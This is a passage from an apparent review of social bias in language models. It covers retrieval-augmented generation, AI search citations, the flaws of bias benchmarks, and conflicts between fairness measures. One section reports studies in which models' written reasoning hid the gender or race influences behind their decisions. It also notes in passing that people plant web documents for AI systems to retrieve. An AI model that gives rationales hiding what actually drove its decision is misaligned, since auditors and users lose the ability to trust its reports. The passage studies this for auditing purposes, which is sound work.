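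- $E_b$ is the embedder bias, the average score of the top-ranked document. It includes any skew in the corpus, because an embedder can only retrieve what is there.
- $L_b$ is the model bias, the average score of the answers when the model receives no document.
- $R_b$ is the output bias, the average score of the answers when the model does receive the top-ranked document.
- $s$ is the sensitivity, or how strongly the output responds to the documents. If $s$ is 1, raising the embedder bias by 0.1 raises the output bias by 0.1. If $s$ is 0, the documents have no effect.
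- $\epsilon$ is the error, which covers everything else, such as irrelevant or low-quality documents.

For gender, the researchers used 145 questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer correctly, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" For politics, they used 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer, and measured the probability the model gave each answer. Another language model judged which way the documents leaned. On political documents, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so the political scores are fairly rough.

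They then retrained an embedder many times to give it different biases, selected 20 versions for each topic, and connected each version to six answering models. For each model, the output bias plotted against the embedder bias was close to a straight line, with slope $s$.

Two published points on each line are enough to estimate the slope. With the original embedder, which had a gender bias of -0.25, the output bias of Llama 8B was -0.62. The output bias reached zero when the embedder bias was 0.38. That gives

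$$s\approx\frac{0-(-0.62)}{0.38-(-0.25)}\approx 0.98$$

With a neutral embedder, the output bias of Llama 8B would be about $-0.62+0.98\times0.25$, or -0.37. The table gives the corresponding estimate for each of the six models.

| Model | Gender: model bias | Gender: $s$ | Gender: output with neutral retrieval | Politics: model bias | Politics: $s$ | Politics: output with neutral retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
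| Llama 8B | -0.52 | 0.98 | -0.37 | -0.85 | 0.60 | -0.24 |
| Llama 70B | -0.61 | 0.95 | -0.32 | -0.89 | 0.93 | -0.10 |
| Llama 405B | -0.57 | 1.12 | -0.36 | -0.81 | 1.00 | -0.04 |
| Gemma 9B | -0.53 | 0.85 | -0.30 | -0.14 | 0.29 | -0.13 |
| Gemma 27B | -0.51 | 0.83 | -0.31 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | -0.67 | 1.05 | -0.40 | -0.81 | 0.54 | -0.29 |

When retrieval is neutral on gender, more than half of each model's own gender bias remains. If every answer names one man or one woman, an output bias of -0.37 means that about 69% of the names are men's. The output bias reached zero only when the documents leaned toward women, so an operator would have to offset the model's bias with documents biased the other way.

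One reason may be that a neutral average can include documents that don't indicate a gender. Suppose that, out of 100 top-ranked documents, 30 are about women, 30 are about men, and 40 mention no one. The embedder bias is zero. If Llama 8B follows the 60 documents about women or men and falls back on its own bias of -0.52 for the other 40, the output bias is $0.4\times(-0.52)$, or about -0.21.

In politics, neutral retrieval removes much more of the bias, at least in the models that had a strong one. Llama 405B had a political bias of -0.81 without a document, and neutral retrieval would bring it to about -0.04. The formula is off by 0.77 here, nearly as much as the model bias. An error that large, in the same direction for all four strongly biased models, is unlikely to be random noise. The prompts may explain part of it, because the political questions that came with a document told the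 model to choose the best answer based on the context, and the gender questions did not. So the straight line describes how outputs change with the documents, but we can't predict the bias of the whole system by adding up the biases of its parts.

Sensitivity measures how far a model follows documents, which is different from how biased it is. Mistral had a strong liberal bias but still followed the documents moderately, while Gemma 27B had no measurable political bias and hardly responded to them. Low sensitivity protects users from a slanted corpus, but it also prevents an operator from correcting the model with better documents. In further tests, Kim and colleagues could not bring the political bias of Qwen 2 7B to zero with any of their embedders, because the model had a strong bias and very low sensitivity. Sensitivity also differed between the two topics, and the researchers expect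 it to change with the prompt.

### Answers from several passages

Kim and colleagues gave the model only one document, but most systems use several. *Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems* (Avula, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave models 8, 16 or 32 passages and asked open-ended questions, such as what factors had shaped a topic. It measured how far the passages departed from a target distribution for gender and world region. It then measured the answer's departure from that target by weighting passages more heavily if they supported more of the answer's central sentences.

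With eight passages in the prompt, each one-unit increase in the unfairness of retrieval was associated with a 0.969-unit increase in the unfairness of the answer. That increase fell to 0.800 units with 16 passages and 0.770 with 32. A longer prompt gives the model more material to choose from, but the answers were still less fair than the passages at all three lengths.

A model can therefore add a skew by choosing which evidence to use. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou et al., 2026) tested this with news. For each of 1,907 questions, the researchers gave the model three articles on the same issue, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They split the answers into individual facts and looked for what they call informational bias, in which a true fact appears in a way that may sway the reader. One question was how Dan Bishop's association with President Trump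 had influenced his victory in a North Carolina election. The answer highlighted Trump's rally and the importance of energizing Republican supporters, which was closer to the Fox News article's emphasis than to that of the other two.

The models reproduced slanted facts from some political sides more than from others, even though the prompt included all three. Newer and larger models were no less biased, although the side they favored most changed between generations. Avula and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models gave fairer answers. But they measured which groups the supporting passages described, and a model could improve on that measure without getting better at spotting slanted facts. People also find slanted facts hard to identify. Five annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were biased, and the full benchmark relies on automated labels modeled on theirs.

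### When the documents are stereotyped

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2026) controlled the bias in the documents directly. They used BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes. In one example, a board meeting can't start because a man and a woman are late, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score for such questions is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype.

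Zhang and colleagues combined nine collections of sentences that researchers had written or gathered to study bias. The resulting corpus had 64,142 sentences, each treated as a document. Many came in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men, so the team could build one corpus of stereotypes, one of anti-stereotypes and one with both. The system retrieved ten sentences for each question.

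On the gender questions, the stereotyped corpus raised the bias score of all 16 models. For ten of them, the 95% confidence intervals with and without retrieval didn't overlap. Scores also rose for models with little bias of their own. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct went from -0.45% to 12.21%, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, went from 2.12% to 9.67%. The scores rose even though the prompt warned that the retrieved sentences might contain stereotypes and told the model to focus on the question.

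The pattern mostly held when the researchers machine-translated the corpus into Chinese and Japanese. Averaged over five models, the gender score rose from 8.96% to 31.76% in Chinese and from 1.50% to 11.22% in Japanese. The age score in Japanese fell slightly, from 24.64% to 23.79%. That score was already high, and some Japanese translations lost details of the original sentences.

Stereotypes about one group can also affect answers about another. The corpus covered only gender, age, race and religion, but it raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on questions about physical appearance from 10.79% to 23.54%. Removing the documents about one stereotype may therefore not prevent bias in answers to questions about it.

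Zhang and colleagues say that retrieval amplified the bias, meaning that it rose above the model's level without documents. The answers were still much less skewed than the documents. When the share of stereotyped sentences in the corpus fell from 100% to 0%, the score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct dropped steadily from 24.01% to 10.17%. On the scale Kim and colleagues use, this drop is a change of only 0.14 in the answers as the documents went from 1 to -1, a sensitivity of about 0.07. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that a model would follow an article about a famous woman more readily than a sweeping claim about women. The effect was also smaller when the question itself contained the answer.

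### When the documents are ordinary text

Few operators would fill a corpus with stereotypes. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) used text that nobody had chosen for its bias. One source was WikiText-103, a set of good Wikipedia articles, and the other was a random sample of C4, a large collection of web pages. The system retrieved five passages of about 250 words each.

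Their main test asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two words, where one word fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score for each sentence was

$$\max\{0,\ \log P(\text{stereotyped})-\log P(\text{anti-stereotyped})\}$$

Retrieval lowered the average bias score from 2.72 to 2.33 with WikiText-103 and to 2.31 with C4. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.72 means the stereotyped word is about 15 times as probable as the other, and 2.33 means about 10 times. The score fell for nine of ten types of bias. Parihar and Cheng think varied context disrupts the model's habitual associations. Bias also fell on BOLD and HolisticBias, two tests that compare the tone or content of longer answers about different groups. Retrieved encyclopedia text could improve these scores simply by making all the answers sound more alike.

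The researchers then asked the model to reason step by step and cite the documents before answering. With retrieval, the score rose to 3.41 for WikiText-103 and 3.53 for C4. Without retrieval, step-by-step reasoning had barely changed the score, from 2.72 to 2.77, so the increase came from the combination. Parihar and Cheng suggest that when a model has to justify its choice, it builds explicit arguments out of stereotyped associations.

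The increase could also come from greater confidence, because the formula counts a preference for the stereotyped word but sets the opposite preference to zero. If two sentences have differences of 1 and -1, the negative one becomes zero and the average is 0.5. If reasoning makes the model three times as confident in both cases, the differences become 3 and -3 and the average rises to 1.5, even though the model still has no overall leaning. Zhang and colleagues subtract anti-stereotyped answers from stereotyped ones, so their score would stay at zero. Applying that calculation to the reasoning experiment would show how much of the increase is bias and how much is confidence.

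### Why the two results differ

Both studies tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the choice of model can't explain why bias rose in one and fell in the other. Wu and colleagues also tested it, in a further experiment that combined BBQ questions with ordinary Wikipedia text. The table shows results for this model. The scales differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Measure | Retrieved text | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
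| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues: net stereotyped answers about gender | Stereotypes | 5.65% | 14.68% |
| Zhang and colleagues: the same | Stereotypes and anti-stereotypes | 5.65% | 6.80% |
| Zhang and colleagues: the same | Anti-stereotypes | 5.65% | 0.74% |
| Parihar and Cheng: preference for the stereotyped word | WikiText-103 | 2.72 | 2.33 |
| Parihar and Cheng: the same | C4 | 2.72 | 2.31 |
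| Wu and colleagues: failures to answer "unknown" about rich and poor people | Wikipedia | 20.3% | 37.9% |

The first three rows use the same model, questions and retriever, but the score ranges from 0.74% to 14.68% depending on the corpus. The mixed corpus changed the score only slightly. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of documents. Zhang and colleagues tested documents that closely matched the stereotypes in the questions, while Parihar and Cheng tested documents that mostly had nothing to do with them.

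But ordinary text isn't always harmless. In the last row, Wikipedia passages nearly doubled how often the model failed to give the right answer, "unknown". When it wrongly named a group, it chose poor people about 76% of the time without retrieval and 80% with it. Retrieval mostly made the model guess more often, with little change in which group it chose. Retrieval had the same effect when Wu and colleagues asked which of two people was relevant to a topic and neither was, reducing the share of correct answers from 52% to 22%. A test that forces the model to choose between two words can't detect this increase in guessing, because the model has no way to decline.

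The BBQ questions that Wu and colleagues used were all about wealth and poverty, and socioeconomic bias is the one type that rose in Parihar and Cheng's main test, from 2.07 to about 2.5. The two studies may therefore agree about that type, so the test format may not be why ordinary text looked harmful on BBQ and helpful on sentence pairs.

Results from a second model, Mistral 7B, are better evidence that the choice of test matters. With the same ordinary documents, its score on the sentence pairs rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with WikiText-103 and 1.56 with C4, while its overall score on HolisticBias fell from 0.48 to 0.41 with both. Two operators who each ran a different one of these tests could reach opposite conclusions. The sentence-pair results also show that the choice of model does matter, though only for the size and direction of small changes, but Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment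 only once.

Stereotyped documents probably push answers toward stereotypes reliably, while ordinary documents probably have smaller effects that vary with the model, the topic and the test. Removing the stereotyped documents may not be enough, since earlier research that Parihar and Cheng cite found that RAG made answers less fair even with a corpus cleaned of biased content. A direct comparison would give the same models stereotyped and ordinary passages of equal length and score their answers to the same questions.

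### What AI search tools retrieve

When a chatbot searches the web, its retrieval corpus is whatever the search tool can find, and no one has curated it for balance. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares ordinary Google results with two AI tools, Search GPT and the AI Overviews that Google generates for some searches. Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three, appearing for 81% of queries in the ordinary results, 49% in Search GPT and 28% in AI Overviews.

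The tools otherwise draw on quite different sources. The 100 sites that AI Overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with those in Google's ordinary results, but Search GPT's top 100 overlapped by only about a quarter with either. About 27% of Search GPT's sources were encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for the two Google systems. Search GPT cited a median of only three sources per answer, so one slanted page could make up a third of the cited evidence.

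The mix of sources is different again in Chinese. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) sorts about 159,000 citations by type of website. News media supplied 28.8%, and the combined share for news media, industry portals, and social media and independent creators was about 69%. Some tools relied on relatively few sites. The Qwen app drew 22,000 citations from 975 domains, while DeepSeek used the broadest range.

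These counts describe types of sites and can't show which way the pages lean, but they suggest that a slant can reach an answer through retrieval as well as training. Even if a developer removed all the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese training data, the model might still retrieve some of it from a news site. People can also plant documents online in the hope that AI systems will retrieve and repeat them.

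Some of the pages these tools find are written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through software that detects AI-written text. The software classified about 16% of the sources as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. All four tools cited such pages. The figure depends on the detector's accuracy and covers only English questions relevant to the United States.

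To tell whether search tools prefer AI-written pages, we would need to compare the 16% with the share of AI-written pages among all those the tools could have cited. Controlled experiments find such a preference in many neural retrievers, which rank a passage written by a language model above a human one with a similar meaning. Researchers have offered several explanations, including that retrievers favor predictable wording. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the preference to the retrievers' training. Retrievers learn from examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, and if the relevant ones happen to share surface features with AI-written text, retrievers can learn to reward those features instead of the content. In that case, the retriever inherits the preference from its training data, and different training examples might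 prevent it.

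## What bias tests can and cannot detect

Correcting a bias requires measuring it before and after, and the result can depend on which test is used. With the same retrieved documents, Mistral 7B became more biased on one test and less biased on another. Tests can also miss a bias completely, and even perfect tests would not settle some disputes about bias.

### Tests on data

The simplest way to look for bias in a text collection is with word lists. A researcher might count how many sentences about engineers contain "he" or "his" and how many contain "she" or "her". This takes little enough computation to run on trillions of words, but it misses sentences that convey gender in other ways, such as with a first name.

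Co-occurrence counts can detect associations such as the one between "Italy" and "lazy". Suppose a corpus has a million passages, of which 2,000 contain "Italy", 1,000 contain "lazy" and 8 contain both. We would expect two passages to contain both by chance, so the pair is four times as common as expected, and its pointwise mutual information is $\log_2 4 = 2$. A passage that objects to the stereotype of lazy Italians raises this number as much as one that repeats it.

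Classifiers are models that label whole documents or pictures, so they can handle opinions and faces, which have no fixed vocabulary. But their errors affect the counts. The models Ceron and colleagues used to label articles missed more left-leaning than right-leaning ones, and some toxicity classifiers flag harmless text by minority writers as toxic.

None of these methods can predict what a model will do with the data. If a corpus uses "he" 90% of the time, the model's answers could use it 75% or 98.8% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature.

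### Tests on models

One type of test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two paired sentences. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The Black man was aggressive" and "The White man was aggressive". The score records only which sentence in each pair is more probable, so a tiny preference counts as much as a large one. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

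Another type of test uses ambiguous questions. *BBQ* (2021), the benchmark that several of the retrieval studies used, covers nine social dimensions relevant to English speakers in the US. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, and a model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype. BBQ also has versions with enough information to answer. If the text added that Maria lifts the heavier weights, "Maria" would be correct.

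A third type of test swaps names in a realistic task. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a university application from Christopher Taylor, who had top grades, a modest SAT score of 1130, a computer science club he had founded and a lawn care business. The model rejected him but admitted Christina Taylor, whose application differed only in the name and pronouns. A single pair is weak evidence of bias, because the model samples its words at random and might have decided differently on a second try. Testers need hundreds of pairs to find out whether the decisions tend to favor one group.

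### Missing or disputed group labels

To compare groups, a tester has to know which group each person belongs to, and most datasets don't record this. Names are a common substitute, but a name can suggest ancestry, class, age and religion at once.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used Chilean surnames, including some concentrated in the wealthy neighborhoods of Santiago. These elite surnames are also rarer than most, so a model that treats them differently might be reacting to their rarity rather than their status. The study therefore compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones and ten rare ones with no link to wealth. Even with this control, a surname can't establish any particular person's class.

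The example also shows how local the relevant groups can be. Translating BBQ into Spanish would not produce a single question about these surnames.

### Benchmarks that disagree

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks of abilities and safety. For the bias benchmarks, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative.

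The design of a benchmark affected rankings more than the group it covered. In general, rankings for different groups on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for the same group on different benchmarks. Rankings on BBQ's gender questions, for instance, should have been closer to rankings on another benchmark's gender questions than to rankings on BBQ's race questions.

Some bias benchmarks seem to measure something else, such as reasoning ability. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This may be because a model can answer "John" to the gym question either because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model, so a model can look fairer than its predecessor just because it reasons better.

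Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender, age and education. It scores a model as biased if it predicts this for a larger share of one group than another. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more information about real income inequality may score worse for that reason. Someone who wanted predictions to match real incomes would rank the same models differently.

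When bias benchmarks agree only weakly, a good result on one is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others. The benchmarks may still be well made, because bias comes in several kinds, and a model could avoid stereotypes but still make unequal decisions.

### Flawed test items

Some test items don't measure what their writers intended. According to earlier research summarized in *Lost in Translation* (2026), many items in widely used benchmarks don't clearly express a stereotype, and small rewordings that preserve the meaning can change the conclusions. *BiAxisBias* (2026) adds that formatting and the design of the answer options also affect results. For example, some models tend to pick the first option whatever it says, which looks like bias if the stereotyped answer often comes first.

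Such problems are also common outside bias testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area that affects whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

### Averages that hide opposite shifts

If a change to a model makes ten biased answers unbiased and ten unbiased answers biased, the share of biased answers stays the same, even though twenty users would get a different answer.

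A model's overall bias score can stay about the same while its individual answers change. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found this after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware. The study compared ten models with five quantized versions of each. When the overall bias score had not changed significantly, 13 to 14% of answers still changed on two multiple-choice tests, one of them BBQ. On a test of longer conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. That figure is less certain because another model judged the responses, and that model had overstated the changes on some of the other datasets.

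The shifts can also favor one group over another. For Qwen 2.5 14B, compression reduced biased answers about short people by 10.3% and increased those about men by 7%. Low-confidence answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as high-confidence ones. A developer who corrects bias in a model and then compresses it would need to repeat the tests on the compressed version for each group separately.

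### Refusals and guesses that score as zero bias

The net score for BBQ's ambiguous questions, stereotyped minus anti-stereotyped answers, is also a product of two factors:

$$s=(1-\text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1\right)$$

Here $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of times the model names a person instead of answering "unknown", and $n_{\text{stereotyped}}$ is how many of those answers fit the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions, gives 15 stereotyped answers and 5 that go against the stereotype, the score is $0.2\times(30/20-1)$, or 10%.

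There are two easy ways to score zero. A model that always answers "unknown" is 100% accurate on these questions, which makes the first factor zero. A model that never answers "unknown" but guesses at random will name the stereotyped person about half the time, which makes the second factor zero. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) calls such results "vacuous neutrality".

In tests of nine small models, most bias scores were within 15 percentage points of zero. But on ambiguous questions about age and nationality, Llama 3.2 3B had an F1 score, a common measure of correct answers, of less than 9%. Its F1 score exceeded 80% when the text gave the answer. The model could usually find an answer in the text, but it rarely identified questions that the text didn't answer, and its wrong guesses roughly cancelled out in the bias score.

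BBQ's informative questions can expose a model that always answers "unknown", but CrowS-Pairs, the test of paired sentences, has no comparable check. An untrained copy of OLMo 2 scored 46% on CrowS-Pairs, closer to the neutral 50% than the trained model's score.

### Explicit answers and implicit associations

A model can also pass a well-designed test for biased associations and still have them. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first ran GPT-4 on existing benchmarks. It correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, and it wrote about different social groups with similar sentiment.

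The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people connect a group with a trait. They gave the model a list of words and had it write one of two group words after each. In one run, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave seven to each. Five of the girls' subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the boys' were sciences. The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

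$$b=\frac{5}{7}+\frac{5}{7}-1\approx 0.43$$

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete one. In a run with "black" and "white", GPT-4 scored 1 by giving all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across eight models, the researchers found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

Researchers also tested GPT-4's decisions by having it write profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". The bias was smaller when the researchers described only one person and asked a yes-or-no question. In other areas, such as judgments about people's dialects, preference training can also hide prejudice without removing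 it.

When GPT-4 did the word test and then made a decision in the same prompt, a one-unit increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the model's own word pairs were in the text when it made the decision, so it may just have continued the pattern. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision tasks mirror the word test, which may make the tasks less realistic. They also want models to keep some associations, because a model with none couldn't recognize a stereotype.

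Reasoning before answering can change a model's result. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
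| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so something other than reasoning could explain part of the drop. The Claude row compares one model with reasoning off and on. The weights are the same in both conditions, so the association may still be there despite the lower score with reasoning on. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could bring the bias back.

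There is also evidence that associations may not affect decisions much. Abdullah X had eight models divide 100 probability points among status levels for each Chilean surname. Seven of them gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. The difference ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same models then scored made-up candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changing. For five models, the effect of an elite surname was negligible, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were too imprecise or too close to that limit to tell whether the effect was negligible, but none showed a large advantage for elite surnames. Models with stronger associations did not reliably make more biased decisions, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

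These results may differ from those of Bai and colleagues because the models had different amounts of other evidence. Nothing in the workshop task makes Ben or Julia the better choice, so even a weak association can determine the answer. Each of Abdullah X's candidates came with four kinds of relevant evidence. If this explanation is right, implicit associations matter most when a model has little other evidence, which is also when BBQ's ambiguous questions should detect them. GPT-4 passed those questions because they offered "not enough info" as an option, which the workshop task did not.

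### Biases that the stated reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning included everything that affected a decision, an auditor could find bias by reading it. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated pipeline to look for influences that the reasoning leaves out.

1. Software sorts a set of applications into ten clusters and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes concepts that might influence a decision, such as gender or formal writing. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
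2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or emphasizes the concept and one that removes it. Another model checks whether anything else changed. This check removed 42% of the proposed concepts.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. When the two decisions differ, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the concept. The pipeline drops the concept if this happens in more than 30% of such pairs.
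5. The remaining concepts go through the same steps with more applications, until the result is clear or the applications run out.

The pipeline decides whether an effect is real with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different decisions. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepted only the version with the concept, and $n_-$ the number in which it accepted only the other version. If the concept has no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. In its simplest form, the test calculates

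$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_+-n_-)^2}{n_++n_-}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have different decisions, 65 in one direction and 35 in the other. Then $\chi^2=900/100=9$, which chance would produce only about 0.3% of the time. Testing 50 concepts at the usual 5% threshold would let two or three pass by luck, so the pipeline divides the threshold by the number of concepts (the Bonferroni correction). The threshold becomes 0.1%, and the 65 to 35 split fails. A split of 70 to 30 would give $\chi^2=16$ and pass easily.

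Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The effects that passed ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted the female version of an applicant 4.3 points more often, and its reasoning cited gender in only 10.9% of the pairs where its decisions differed. In one pair, it called Christopher's SAT score a "significant hurdle" but suggested that Christina's might not fully reflect her potential.

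In another pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the income as a possible sign of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model praised the income as strong. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias, and an output filter that checks a model's reasoning would have the same problem.

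All the gender effects favored women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favored minority groups. In the hiring test by Bai and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 suggested lower-status jobs for people with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names. The two findings don't conflict, because the models and tasks differ. But an auditor who looked only for discrimination against women and minorities would have missed the later effects, which favored these groups.

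The pipeline also found effects that hand-made tests of demographic bias would not cover. Two Gemma models preferred loan applications written in formal language. QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require the language. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave it to others to judge which shifts are unfair.

To check the pipeline, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favor or penalize certain concepts. The pipeline caught 85% of these planted biases, but it can't find a bias that the first language model fails to propose. All the hiring tests used one software engineering job. A short list of findings doesn't prove that a model is fair. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unstated biases partly because race and gender appear so often in its output that the pipeline dropped many of the concepts. About a third of the effects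 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The intervals appear to ignore that the applications were paired, which would make them wider than necessary, but the smallest effects still need replication.

### Whether the record matches the world

Some tests compare a model's decisions with records about people, but they can't show whether those records are biased. Suppose a company's records rate 50% of the workers in group A as good, but only 20% of those in group B. Group B may have done worse, or half the workers in each group may have been good and managers overlooked 60% of the good ones in group B. The records would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of the records alone can show which is true.

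*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision should depend on, such as ability, from the available measurements, such as ratings. If we assume that "what you see is what you get", the measurements are accurate, and a fair system should treat people with similar ratings similarly, even if one group does better overall. If we assume instead that "we're all equal", any difference between the groups comes from the measurement, and a fair system should correct for it. A system that is fair under one assumption can be unfair under the other.

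The company could get other evidence by asking outside experts to judge anonymous samples of work. Guilbeault's team used Census data as outside evidence to show that the age gap between women and men in online images doesn't exist in the workforce. But expert judgments are measurements too, and people can question them on the same grounds.

Even an accurate record, such as one showing that most dental assistants in the US are women, doesn't settle what a model should do. Shrestha and Srinivasan observe that computer scientists usually count any difference between groups as bias, whereas psychologists regard a model that matches the real world as accurate. They argue that equal shares could be the wrong target in health care because some risks vary with age and sex.

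### When fairness measures conflict

Even if everyone trusts the records, a system usually can't be fair by every measure. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. Four numbers describe the results for each group:

- The base rate, $p$, is the share of people who would default.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who would default.
- The miss rate is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
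- The false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model wrongly flags.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first three determine the fourth. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ would default, and the model correctly flags $(1-\text{miss rate})\,pN$ of them. For each correct flag, there are $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the $(1-p)N$ reliable borrowers gives

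$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate})$$

Suppose the model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The formula gives false positive rates of $1\times0.25\times0.8=0.20$ for group A and $0.25\times0.25\times0.8=0.05$ for group B, so a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B.

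With 1,000 people in each group, 500 in group A would default. The model flags 400 of them and 100 of the 500 reliable borrowers. In group B, 200 would default, and the model flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 reliable borrowers.

The bank can make the false positive rates equal, but only by letting another measure differ. The table shows one example of each choice.

| What the bank makes equal | Group A: precision / miss rate / false positive rate | Group B: precision / miss rate / false positive rate |
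| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision and miss rate | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Miss rate and false positive rate | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Precision and false positive rate | 0.80 / 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0.05 |

In the second row, half the flags in group B are wrong. In the third, the model misses 80% of the defaulters in group A. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

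*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result. One might want a score of 70% to mean a 70% chance of default in both groups, defaulters to have the same average score in both groups, and borrowers who repay to have the same average score in both. All three can hold only if both groups default at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

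One reply to this conflict is that the model's use determines which errors matter, so nobody needs to equalize every measure at once. If the bank rejects everyone the model flags, wrong flags harm reliable borrowers, so the false positive rate should be similar across groups. If a charity uses the same flags to offer free debt advice, the people it misses lose out, so the miss rate matters more. If a loan officer makes the final decision, precision should be equal across groups so that a flag is equally reliable for both. The conflict is also mild when the groups have similar base rates. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the same precision and miss rate give false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.16.

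There is good reason not to treat the mathematics as proof that fairness is impossible. But the bank, its reliable applicants and the people who would default may each prefer a different fairness measure, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use. Choosing a measure also requires accurate base rates. A bank learns who defaults only among the people it lends to, so if it has spent years turning away reliable applicants from one group, it may have too little information to know that group's real base rate.

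## Rebalancing and rewriting the training data

The earliest place to correct a bias is in the training data. A developer can change how often each kind of example appears, how much weight it gets in training, or its content. These methods work well on a small table of records but are harder to use on web text and pictures, because nobody has labeled most of the attributes that would need balancing.

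### Resampling and reweighing

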